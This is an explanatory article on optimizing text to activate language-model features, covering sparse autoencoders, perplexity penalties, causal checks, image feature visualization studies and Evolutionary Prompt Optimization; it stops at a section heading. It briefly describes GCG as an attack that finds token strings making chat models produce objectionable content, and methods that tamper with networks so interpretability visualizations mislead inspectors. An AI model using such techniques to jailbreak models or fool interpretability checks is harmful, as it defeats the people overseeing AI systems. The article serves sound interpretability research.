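# Fluency constraints and causal checks on text optimized to activate a feature in a language model

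## Optimized text, the features it activates, and two kinds of control

Optimized text is a sequence of tokens that a search procedure has assembled to maximize some quantity inside a language model. The quantity is usually the activation of a feature, a direction or unit inside the network whose activation researchers take to track some property of the input, such as whether it contains French or a request for a refund. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what the parts of a trained network compute, treat the text as evidence about what the feature encodes. But the search can select any text that produces a high activation. That text may have the property that the feature tracks in ordinary writing, or it may raise the activation by a means that ordinary writing never uses. Researchers can control for this in two ways, by keeping the text fluent and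 by checking whether the activation arises and affects the output as it does on natural text, meaning text that people wrote or that comes from an ordinary corpus.

### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which explains the process for non-experts, gives the example of "Colosseum", which one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 splits into four tokens. The model maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, and its layers then revise these vectors in sequence. Within a layer, attention brings information to the current position from earlier positions in the text, but never from later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network of units called neurons, transforms the vector at each position separately.

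The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. The activations at one position across the layers make up the residual stream, the model's running state for that token. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into the model's predicted probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

### What a feature is, and how a sparse autoencoder computes one

The field has no agreed definition of a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists three uses of the word: individual neurons, elements of a learned dictionary, and nodes of a circuit, which is a subnetwork that accounts for some behavior. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede that satisfying formal definitions are elusive, but add that confused concepts can still be useful. A loose definition is enough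 for optimizing text, because the search only requires a number to maximize. That number may be the output of a single neuron, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) still trace circuits directly on neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. It may also be the dot product of the activation vector with a chosen direction, which measures how far the vector extends in that direction.

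Many researchers prefer directions because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so some overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case with three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. When one feature is active at strength 1, a measurement along either of the other two directions gives −0.5. Discarding negative measurements therefore recovers the features exactly, provided that only one is active at a time. If all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish this from a state with no active features. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is inactive on most text.

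A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites an activation vector *x* as a few active features from a large dictionary, in two steps. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, state both steps with matrices. Feature by feature, their equations come to

$$z_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

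The encoder first computes an activation $z_i$ for each feature *i*. It takes the dot product of *x* with the feature's direction $e_i$, one column of the encoder's matrix, adds a number $b_i$, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then multiplies each activation by the feature's vector $d_i$, one row of the decoder's matrix, and adds up the results and a constant vector *c* to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of *x*. The SAE is trained to reconstruct *x* accurately with few active features.

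For example, a hypothetical feature that seems to track refund requests might have $b_i = -1$ and a σ that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a customer's complaint gives $e_i \cdot x = 7$, the feature's activation is 6. If a recipe gives $e_i \cdot x = 0.8$, adding $b_i$ gives −0.2, so the activation is zero. The feature has an activation at every token position, so a search must also specify which one to maximize. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses the activation at the last token.

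### Why researchers search for text

The usual way to interpret a feature is to run the model over a corpus, collect the maximally activating examples (the passages on which the feature fires most strongly), and look for what they have in common. This method is simple and stays close to the text that models actually process, but the interpretation depends on the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, advise researchers to repeat the process on several datasets, because common corpora cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

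A search for text that activates a feature can go outside the corpus. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) argue in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* that the feature's strongest triggers may be missing from the data, or so rare that finding one would mean scanning an enormous amount of text.

Optimizing text can also separate concepts that are correlated in a corpus. Suppose that every passage about inheritance law in some corpus happens to be in German. The top passages for a feature that fires on them cannot show whether it tracks inheritance law or German, and reading more of the same corpus will not help. A search is not limited to the corpus, so it can find English text about inheritance law or a German recipe. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argued earlier, in *Feature Visualization*, that optimization in image models separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely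 accompanies the cause.

The methods also differ in how much compute they need. Scanning a corpus takes a lot, but one scan covers thousands of features. Optimization must be run separately for each feature, so its compute grows in proportion to the number of features. Scanning therefore takes less compute per feature when surveying a whole SAE dictionary, while optimization takes less for a handful of features or for a direction that nobody has scanned for before.

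Cardoso and colleagues also credit the method with constructing inputs that cause the activation, whereas a corpus provides only correlations. The text does cause the activation, but the way it does so may have little to do with what the feature does on natural text. Thompson and colleagues themselves warn that the highest-scoring prompts can mislead when they do not represent how the feature typically functions.

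### Four things a high activation can mean

A formula that Shi and colleagues give for linear measurements helps to sort the possibilities. Suppose that the activation vector *x* is a sum of feature directions $w_j$, each multiplied by the strength $f_j$ of its feature, plus a remainder ξ that the listed features do not account for. The encoder's measurement for feature *i* then splits into three parts:

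$$e_i \cdot x = \underbrace{(e_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (e_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{cross-talk}} + \underbrace{e_i \cdot \xi}_{\text{residual}}$$

The SAE outputs only the total, after the shift and σ, so an activation of 6 looks the same whichever part produced it. The next four examples are invented and concern the refund feature.

In the ordinary-trigger case, the search returns "I want my money back for this broken kettle." The corpus contains many such sentences, the signal term accounts for the whole measurement of 7, and the optimized text agrees with the maximally activating examples. The researcher learns little new from this result but isn't misled by it.

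*A real trigger that is rare in the corpus.* The search returns "Pray restore to me the guineas I paid for this kettle." The corpus consists of recent web pages and contains nothing like it. The signal term again causes the activation, since the model represents the old-fashioned request as a request for a refund. Researchers who optimize text hope to find examples like this, which show that the feature's scope is wider than the corpus suggested.

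*Interference from unrelated features.* The search returns "oboe gravel Tuesday ferry lemma" and more words of the same sort, none of which concern refunds. The text activates 35 unrelated features at strength 2, and the direction of each overlaps with the refund feature's encoder column by 0.1. Any one of them adds 0.2 to the measurement, which the shift of −1 would cancel. Together they add 7, as much as the genuine complaint. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes this mechanism in toy and image models. Learned shifts suppress the small overlaps that occur in normal use, but an adversary can coordinate many overlaps so that their sum overwhelms the shift. A search that maximizes a feature acts as such an adversary, even if the person running it does not intend an attack.

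Optimized text can activate a feature by moving the activation vector along a direction in which natural text hardly varies. Suppose the search returns a run of stray brackets, broken characters and half-words. The encoder column has a component of 0.2 along one such direction. Natural text never varies by more than 0.5 along it, so the direction normally contributes at most 0.1. This string moves the vector 35 units along it and adds 7, so the residual term accounts for the feature's activation. Interference combines familiar directions in an unfamiliar way, whereas this text puts the model in an internal state that no corpus passage produces. Later layers may ignore such a direction or respond to it strongly. A direction that later layers read even though natural inputs hardly vary along it is called a dormant direction.

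A real search can mix these. A text might contain a request for a refund followed by odd tokens that add another 3 to the score. A researcher who reads the whole text as a description of what the feature represents would be partly right.

### Measuring fluency: cross-entropy and perplexity

The strings in the last two examples look nothing like writing, and the most direct remedy is to penalize such strings during the search. This requires a measure of fluency, which can be computed from a language model's predictions. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. Lower values of either mean more predictable text.

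Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. The cross-entropy is the average of these, 1.39, and the perplexity is $e^{1.39}$, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If a strange token with probability 1/1024 replaces the third one and, for simplicity, the other probabilities stay the same, the cross-entropy rises to 2.60 and the perplexity to about 13.

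Because the measure is an average, the same strange token has little effect in a longer text. Among 99 tokens that each have a probability of 1/4, it would raise the perplexity only from 4 to about 4.2. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee good writing, since a phrase repeated twenty times soon becomes very easy to predict. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, as Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* notes about comparisons between models.

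A fluency penalty is a term in the search objective that lowers the score of text with high cross-entropy. The search then has to balance activation against fluency. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, an algorithm by Thompson and colleagues, searches for good texts at several penalty strengths at once.

Such a penalty applies to the input text and does not measure any of the three terms of the formula. It makes the gibberish examples less likely to be selected, but it may also penalize the request for guineas more than a modern sentence, even though the request is a real trigger. A fluent sentence about an oboist who crosses a gravel car park to catch the Tuesday ferry could still produce the same interference as the list of words.

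### Upstream and downstream routes

Telling those cases apart requires looking at the computation. The upstream route is the computation by which an input activates a feature, and the downstream route is the computation by which the activated feature affects the output. Sharkey and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that a description of a component can give the cause of its activation or what happens afterwards, and preferably both. In an SAE, the two routes use separate parameters. Liu and Deng write that the encoder column reads from the residual stream and the decoder row writes to it, and that either may carry meaning without the other.

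Causal checks intervene on these routes. Ablation sets a feature or unit to zero, or to a baseline such as its average over a dataset, and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most activations. To ablate an SAE feature, a researcher subtracts $z_i$ times the feature's decoder row from the residual stream and lets the later layers run as usual. Liu and Deng point out that this tests claims about what the feature writes, and is the wrong test for claims about which tokens activate it. To test the upstream route, a researcher has to intervene on the tokens or the layers before the feature and measure the feature's activation.

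Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" toward "Paris". The two prompts share the same grammar and topic, so a shift suggests that the patched component handles information about the landmark. Ablation is less precise because it removes everything the activation carried.

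What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying an activation from a run that shows some behavior into a run that lacks it tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation was necessary. The two results can differ. If an output needs both component A and component B, corrupting A alone destroys the output, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back. Both results hold only for prompts like the ones tested.

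Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. These checks help test a claim near the top of the scale, which is that intervening on the feature changes behavior through the pathway the researcher has in mind. High activation alone cannot support that claim, even when the text is fluent.

Most causal checks, however, were developed for direct edits to activations. Such edits have their own hazards. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an illusion that can arise when researchers intervene along arbitrary subspaces, which are sets of directions. A direct edit also writes the new value straight into the activations, whereas optimized text has to produce it through the tokens and every earlier layer, changing the rest of the activation vector along the way. Patching the refund feature alone would miss this difference, because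 copying an activation of 6 into a third run makes the same edit whether the 6 came from the oboe list or from a customer's complaint. To test what is peculiar to the optimized text, a researcher has to patch much more of the internal state or run the check on the optimized text itself.

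## Image models: are optimized pictures processed like photographs?

Researchers first studied how networks process optimized inputs using image models. The search for an optimized image usually starts from random noise. It computes how every pixel would have to change to raise a unit's activation, shifts the pixels slightly that way, and repeats this several hundred times. The technique dates from 2009, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* gave it the form that later studies treated as standard. The central studies examined Inception-V1, an image classifier from 2015 that is small by today's standards. It sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and each unit in its last layer corresponds to one class.

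### What people can predict from optimized pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well optimized pictures help people predict what activates a feature map, a group of units that apply the same filter at every position in the picture. On each trial, a participant saw reference images for one feature map, which were either optimized pictures or photographs that produced extreme activations. The participant then picked which of two new photographs also activated the feature map strongly. The two new photographs came from opposite ends of the activation range, so the task was about as easy as possible.

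In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly on 82% of trials with optimized pictures and 92% with photographs. Their correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds sooner with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. A second experiment with 23 people replicated the findings, and experts did no better than laypeople. With a single reference image, accuracy was 65% for an optimized picture and 73% for a photograph.

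People therefore learn something about a unit from optimized pictures, but they learn more from photographs. Part of the gap may come from the design. Participants had to judge photographs, and a photograph of a dog's ear looks more like another photograph of one than a swirl of ear-like shapes does. Borowski and colleagues chose natural test images because explanations of a model have to cover its decisions on natural inputs.

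The main argument for optimization is that it isolates what causes a unit to activate. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) tested that claim with a different task, in which participants predicted how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with optimized pictures and 60% with none, and simpler visualizations helped about as much. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) extended the original comparison to other image models, and photographs were more helpful than optimized pictures in all of them.

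### A circuit that separates photographs from optimized pictures

None of these experiments examined how the network itself processes an optimized picture. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues studied this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first released in 2023). They began by building a network in which a unit's optimized picture is unrelated to the photographs that activate the unit.

Suppose that unit *F* in Inception-V1 responds to feathers and unit *D* responds to donuts. The researchers add a classifier *E*, a small network that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for optimized pictures, and three more units:

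$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C.$$

The constant *k* is at least as large as any activation of *D* or *F*. For a photograph, the classifier outputs 1. If *k* = 100 and a photograph of a feather gives *F* = 8 and *D* = 1, then *B* = max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and *C* = max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so *A* outputs 8, the same as *F*. For an optimized picture, the classifier outputs 0. *C* is then 0, because *F* − 100 is negative, and *A* outputs whatever *D* outputs. A search that maximizes *A* therefore produces a picture of a donut, even though only feathers activate *A* in photographs.

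The circuit works because the search starts from noise and never produces pictures that look like photographs. The classifier correctly classified 99.49% of the pictures in a held-out test set. When Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also built a version without a classifier. It adds units that stay inactive on photographs and become active only at the much higher activations that optimization produces. Adding these units to another image classifier, ResNet-50, made the optimized pictures for all 512 units in one layer nearly the same, without changing the network's accuracy.

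Someone who inspects the network's architecture could find these added parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025) showed in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that an adversary doesn't need them. They fine-tuned the existing weights so that, among the unnatural inputs the search passes through, the activation rises as the input approaches a picture of their choice. A second training term kept activations on real images close to their original values. In ResNet-50, they made the search for the "wolf spider" unit produce the fur pattern and eyes of a Dalmatian and the green of its tennis ball. At one such setting, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.8%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly.

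These constructions prove that a unit can behave normally on every photograph even though its optimized picture is misleading. They all require tampering with the network, so they don't show whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues devised a way to check whether an unmodified network processes optimized pictures like photographs, and applied it to Inception-V1. They used the last layer because each unit there is known to represent a particular class. They picked ten classes at random, made ten optimized pictures for each, and recorded the activations in every layer. They then compared pairs of pictures by Spearman correlation. This ranks the values in a layer from lowest to highest for each picture and measures how well the two rankings agree.

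The check uses three comparisons. Two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, give the highest similarity expected of a good optimized picture. Photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an airplane, give the similarity of unrelated pictures. The third comparison pairs photographs of cats with pictures optimized for the "cat" unit. The researchers rescaled the results in each layer so that the same-class value became 1 and the different-class value became 0. For example, if the three correlations in a layer were 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12 (invented numbers), the optimized pictures would score (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10), or 0.1.

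The optimized pictures scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, photographs of a class and its optimized pictures produced activations about as different as photographs from two different classes did. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

A reviewer asked whether the optimized pictures were processed differently from photographs only because they were unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the two baselines with photographs from other datasets, including one containing only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these datasets were still much more similar to each other than optimized pictures were to ImageNet photographs, so an ordinary shift in the data is too small to explain the result.

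Differences in the early layers may not matter. A classifier has to discard differences in color, texture and position, so two inputs could differ greatly at first and still lead to the same later computation. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but argue that a good optimized picture should match photographs in the middle and higher layers, where units respond to parts of objects. They also point out that similar activations in late layers don't prove that the network reached them by the same path.

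The check can't settle this dispute, because it compares activations without intervening on them. It also counts every unit in a layer, including units that respond to the background and don't affect the target. An ablation would be more decisive. A researcher could find the middle-layer units that drive the "cat" unit on photographs, set them to zero while the network processes the optimized picture, and measure whether the "cat" activation falls too. If it does, both inputs activate the "cat" unit at least partly through the same middle-layer units.

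Later evidence suggests that a network often processes optimized pictures differently from photographs, even in its late layers. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested a version of ResNet-50 on pictures that the standard method had optimized for the network's own class units. The network assigned only 21% of them to the intended class. The search had raised the intended unit's activation, but had often raised another unit's even more. In a two-dimensional projection of the second-to-last layer, the standard pictures for five dog breeds all fell on a single point, away from all the photographs.

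### Helping a viewer and following a natural path

The layer comparison can be reconciled with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues found, because the two studies answer different questions. Their participants used the optimized picture as a hint about other images. If the picture is full of stripes, a person can guess that striped photographs activate the unit, however the network reached a high activation on the picture itself. The layer comparison examines only the network. The studies also tested different units, since Borowski and colleagues used feature maps in intermediate layers.

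A picture that fails the layer comparison can therefore still help people, and one that passes can mislead them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass. An optimized picture with realistic cows on grass would resemble the photographs in every layer, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows, so they call the comparison necessary but not sufficient. They also suggest that the unusual processing of optimized pictures may explain why people learn more from photographs.

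### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a better search can't, in general, make the method reliable. They treat a unit as a function *f* that takes an input with *d* values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect search, which finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activations and the values of those activations. A "decoder" is any rule that uses this information to predict *f* on other inputs.

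One decoder always predicts the midpoint between the two activations, and its error is never more than half the range. The theorem states that no decoder can promise anything better. For any decoder *D* and any *f*, another function *f′* of the same kind has the same extreme inputs and activations, and

$$\sup_x \left| f'(x) - D(x) \right| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof needs only simple functions. Suppose the input is a single number, and the search finds an activation of 0 at 0.2 and 1 at 0.8. One function that fits stays at 0 until 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1 at 0.8. Another rises steadily from 0 at 0.2 to 1 at 0.5 and stays there. At 0.5 the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction at that point is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

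The theorem holds for arbitrary functions, for neural networks, and even if the user knows the function always increases or always decreases. A similar result covers the easier task of predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees are possible only under strong assumptions, such as the function being a straight line in one variable. For the easier task, it also helps to know a sufficiently low limit on how steeply the function can change.

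This is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces units on which the decoder fails. It is compatible with the success of human participants, who may guess correctly for many units without knowing in advance which ones. The argument also applies to maximally activating photographs, since two functions can agree on their top photographs and differ elsewhere. It therefore counts against relying on extremes alone, whether they come from an optimizer or a corpus.

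### Making the pictures more natural

Another reply is to make the pictures more natural. The usual objective is *s*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*), where *s* is the activation, *R* penalizes unnatural pictures, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, note that a penalty that matches the structure of natural images is hard to find, so researchers have used substitutes. Some penalize differences between neighboring pixels. Others blur the picture during the search, or shift and rotate it slightly to suppress patterns that depend on exact pixel positions.

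Fel and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed constraint. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimizes only the phases. This prevents the fine-grained noise that otherwise builds up in pictures optimized for large networks. But natural magnitudes don't guarantee a natural picture. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet-50 assigned only 29% of MACO's pictures to the intended class.

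VITAL adjusts a picture until the distribution of its activations in several layers matches that of reference photographs, rather than maximizing an activation. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of these pictures to the right class, and the 58 participants in a user study found them easier to understand than those of other methods. However, the method is less useful for finding triggers that are missing from a corpus. For an internal unit, the reference photographs are the ones that already activate it most, so matching them does little to steer the search toward a trigger they lack.

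*Feature Accentuation* (2024) is the most direct reply to Geirhos and colleagues. Its method starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever activates the feature, while penalizing changes to the activations in an intermediate layer. In the layer comparison, the resulting pictures' activations were, on average, more similar to those of photographs of the class than the photographs' activations were to one another. Without the penalty, the similarity dropped toward that of ordinary optimized pictures.

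This shows that a search can raise an activation while keeping internal states within their natural range. But the penalty acts on almost the same quantity that the check measures, so passing the check is weaker evidence here than it would be for a method that ignored internal activations. The method can also add details that the model had not detected in the original image. When the search started from a photograph of an iguana and maximized the "school bus" unit, bus-like details appeared.

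A third group of methods uses a trained image generator. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, whose weights stay fixed, so that the generated picture activates chosen units in a classifier. Such pictures look realistic, but Fel and colleagues object that nobody can separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, also use a generator, but they draw samples instead of searching for a maximum. They sample from

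$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of a natural image, as a generator estimates it, and *β* sets how strongly the activation counts. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. The single highest-scoring picture, they argue, may be a "super-stimulus" that is unlike any typical image. They tested 100 random features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, at similar activations for each method. On a four-point scale of how clear the shared concept was, human raters gave their pictures an average of 2.92 and MACO's 1.92. This is again evidence about viewers, and it doesn't establish that DINOv3 processes the pictures as it processes photographs.

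Optimized images can produce much stronger activations than natural ones. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studied a model that predicts brain activity. In a face-selective brain region, an optimized pattern produced a predicted response about four times as high as a portrait photograph did. The pattern did this by exciting the model's face-related directions more strongly than a face does, but that doesn't mean the model treats the pattern as a face.

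However, a picture that produces a very high activation is not necessarily misleading. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) optimized inputs for SAE features inside Stable Diffusion. One feature normally peaks at 3 to 4, but the optimized pictures drove it to between 7 and 10.6. They still showed clear diagonal strokes, matching the diagonal composition of the feature's dataset examples. Pictures optimized for single channels of the original layer also drove those channels far above their normal range, but these pictures were mostly uninterpretable. For both features and channels, the search collapsed into noise unless it started from a plausible image.

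### From pixels to tokens

The theoretical argument applies to text with little change. The highest- and lowest-scoring token sequences don't determine a feature's activation on all the others unless the researcher knows more about the feature. A fooling circuit is also conceivable in a language model, because a classifier could easily tell optimized strings of stray brackets from prose. Fluency would make the classifier's task harder by bringing optimized text closer to natural text. The proof that such a circuit works assumes that optimized and natural inputs never overlap.

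Text needs a different search method from images because an optimizer can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a token in small steps, only replace it with another token. Text also has no useful counterparts to wave patterns, blurring and rotation.

In return, text has something that image researchers had to approximate with substitutes: a language model directly gives the probability of any sequence. For a text of *n* tokens with cross-entropy *H*(*x*), the log probability is −*nH*(*x*). Put into the formula of Zhou and colleagues, this gives

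$$\log q(x) = \beta s(x) - nH(x) + \text{constant}.$$

Dividing by *β* leaves *s*(*x*) − (*n*/*β*)*H*(*x*), apart from the constant. For texts of a fixed length, this is the activation minus a fluency penalty of strength *n*/*β*. A search with such a penalty therefore looks for the most probable text under the distribution that Zhou and colleagues sample from.

Optimized text shares two problems with optimized images. The text that activates the feature most may be unlike typical text, just as a super-stimulus is unlike a typical photograph. The fluency constraint also uses probabilities from a trained model, so some words may appear because that model assigns them high probability rather than because they activate the feature.

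The layer comparison can also be applied to language models, and researchers have made related comparisons of activations for prompts, but the baselines are harder to construct. ImageNet has labeled photographs for every unit in a classifier's last layer. An internal feature of a language model has no such labels, so its maximally activating examples would have to serve as the natural class, even though they may cover only part of what the feature responds to. Passages also differ in length, and the activation at each token depends on the text before it. A researcher therefore has to decide which positions to compare before low similarity can count as evidence that the optimized text activates the feature through different computation in earlier layers.

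## Evolutionary Prompt Optimization: trading activation against perplexity

Thompson and colleagues introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) in January 2024. EPO changes a prompt one token at a time, using gradients to find promising replacements and a penalty to keep the text fluent. Their experiments used Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters.

### Choosing which tokens to replace

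EPO extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as an attack on chat models. The attack searches for token strings that make a model produce objectionable content. The same procedure can maximize any score that has a gradient with respect to the input, such as a feature's activation.

A 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allow roughly 600,000 single-token replacements, far too many to run the model on at every step. Some earlier researchers adjusted the tokens' vectors directly, as if they were pixels in an image, and then rounded each vector to the nearest real token. But the rounded text might activate the feature only weakly.

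GCG uses gradients to draw up a shortlist instead. It represents each position in the prompt as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the current token is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this list by the model's embedding matrix gives the same vector as looking the token up, but now the score has a derivative with respect to every entry. Let $g_{p,v}$ be the derivative for token *v* at position *p*. Replacing token *u* with token *v* lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the score is

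$$\Delta \approx g_{p,v} - g_{p,u}.$$

For example, if the derivative at the last position is 0.2 for the current token, "table", and 0.9 for "example", the estimated gain from replacing "table" with "example" is 0.7 (invented numbers). One backward pass through the model gives the estimates for all 600,000 replacements.

The estimates are rough because they assume the score changes linearly from one token to another. Cardoso and colleagues checked them on 50 SAE features, using replacements drawn from the 1,024 highest-ranked tokens. A better rank hardly made an improvement more likely, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the best ranks. Because the estimates are rough, GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist the top *k* tokens at each position. It then picks replacements from the shortlist at random, runs the model on each new prompt, and keeps the one with the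 highest actual score.

### The penalty and its precursor

GCG usually produces gibberish, since fluent text is a tiny fraction of all possible token sequences. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, had already dealt with this problem in a search for task prompts, short texts that help a language model with a job such as judging whether a movie review is positive. Their method, FluentPrompt, minimizes

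$$-\lambda_{\text{task}} \log p(\text{correct label}) - \lambda_{\text{fluency}} \log p(\text{prompt}),$$

where the two weights add up to 1. With GPT-2 large, the prompt 'Kubrick, "The Shining' raised accuracy on movie reviews from 66.5% to 87.5%. A gibberish prompt with a perplexity above one million did no better.

The fluency term also improved average accuracy on all three of their tasks. On Amazon reviews, accuracy rose from 75% to 86% at the best fluency weight, while cross-entropy fell from 14.3 to 10.4. A cross-entropy of 10.4 is still a perplexity of about 33,000, so the typical prompt remained far from fluent. The effect on accuracy could be measured because the task had labeled answers. A feature in a language model has none, so a researcher who penalizes cross-entropy when searching for activating text needs another way to judge whether the result is more informative.

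EPO's objective for a text *x* is

$$L_\lambda(x) = s(x) - \lambda H(x),$$

where *s*(*x*) is again the activation and *H*(*x*) the cross-entropy. The penalty strength λ works as an exchange rate. At λ = 1, a prompt with one more unit of cross-entropy, and so 2.7 times the perplexity, needs at least one more unit of activation to score as well.

No single rate of trading activation against perplexity suits every feature. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons. For a neuron in layer 2, the highest activation among prompts with a perplexity below 100 was 2.59, which is 61% lower than the 6.71 reached without a limit. For a neuron in layer 12, the same limit lowered the highest activation by only 27%, from 6.78 to 4.95.

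### A population of prompts

EPO avoids choosing a rate in advance by searching at eight values of λ together, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Each value has its own slot in a population of eight prompts. The search begins with random 12-token prompts and repeats these steps 300 times:

1. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the objective, including the penalty, and shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
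2. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the shortlist.
3. Run the model on all 256 variants to get their activations and cross-entropies.
4. For each value of λ, put the variant with the highest $L_\lambda$ into that slot.

The same variant can fill several slots. The search performed substantially worse when Thompson and colleagues prevented this. GCG is the special case of EPO with one slot and λ = 0. A run tested about 77,000 prompts and took about 200 seconds on a single GPU.

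The output is a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on both activation and fluency. These range from fluent prompts with modest activations to strange ones with high activations, so a researcher can wait until after the search to choose how much fluency to require.

The search easily gets stuck because it changes only one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone leaves half a word, which lowers fluency and may not raise the activation, so the search never reaches the prompt in which both have changed. To get unstuck, EPO restarts every 30 iterations. It draws a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps only the best prompt for that value, and rebuilds the population from it. The frontier gets much worse at first, but within ten iterations it is typically better everywhere than before the restart. *ContextBench* (Graham,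 Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) later addressed the same weakness by using other language models to rewrite several tokens at once.

The eight slots aren't independent, even with restarts. Cardoso and colleagues point out that all the slots compete in a single pool, so minor variations of one prompt soon fill them. For example, in another experiment, Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that make "grand" the most likely next word, and all seven prompts on the frontier contain the words "speaks during". Such a frontier shows how well one idea works at different levels of fluency, so its seven prompts aren't separate pieces of evidence about the target.

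### Calibrating against ordinary text

A cross-entropy of 5 is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Thompson and colleagues used text from the Pile, the large collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia. Slices of 12 tokens from the Pile have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, a perplexity of about 40, with a standard deviation of 1.1. These values are high for a language model because the first few tokens of a slice have almost no context to predict them from. Two standard deviations above the average is 5.9, so they treat prompts below 6 as reasonably within the range of ordinary text.

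Matching the length matters because the average falls as passages get longer. The cutoff is loose. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 400, and the Pile contains code, tables and fragments of web pages, so text can pass without resembling a sentence.

More importantly, a cross-entropy below 6 doesn't show that a prompt resembles ordinary text. Few slices of the Pile have a cross-entropy above 6, so a prompt above 6 is probably unlike ordinary text, but a prompt below 6 may still combine ordinary words in a way that no writer would. The results for one neuron include such a prompt.

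### Six prompts for one neuron

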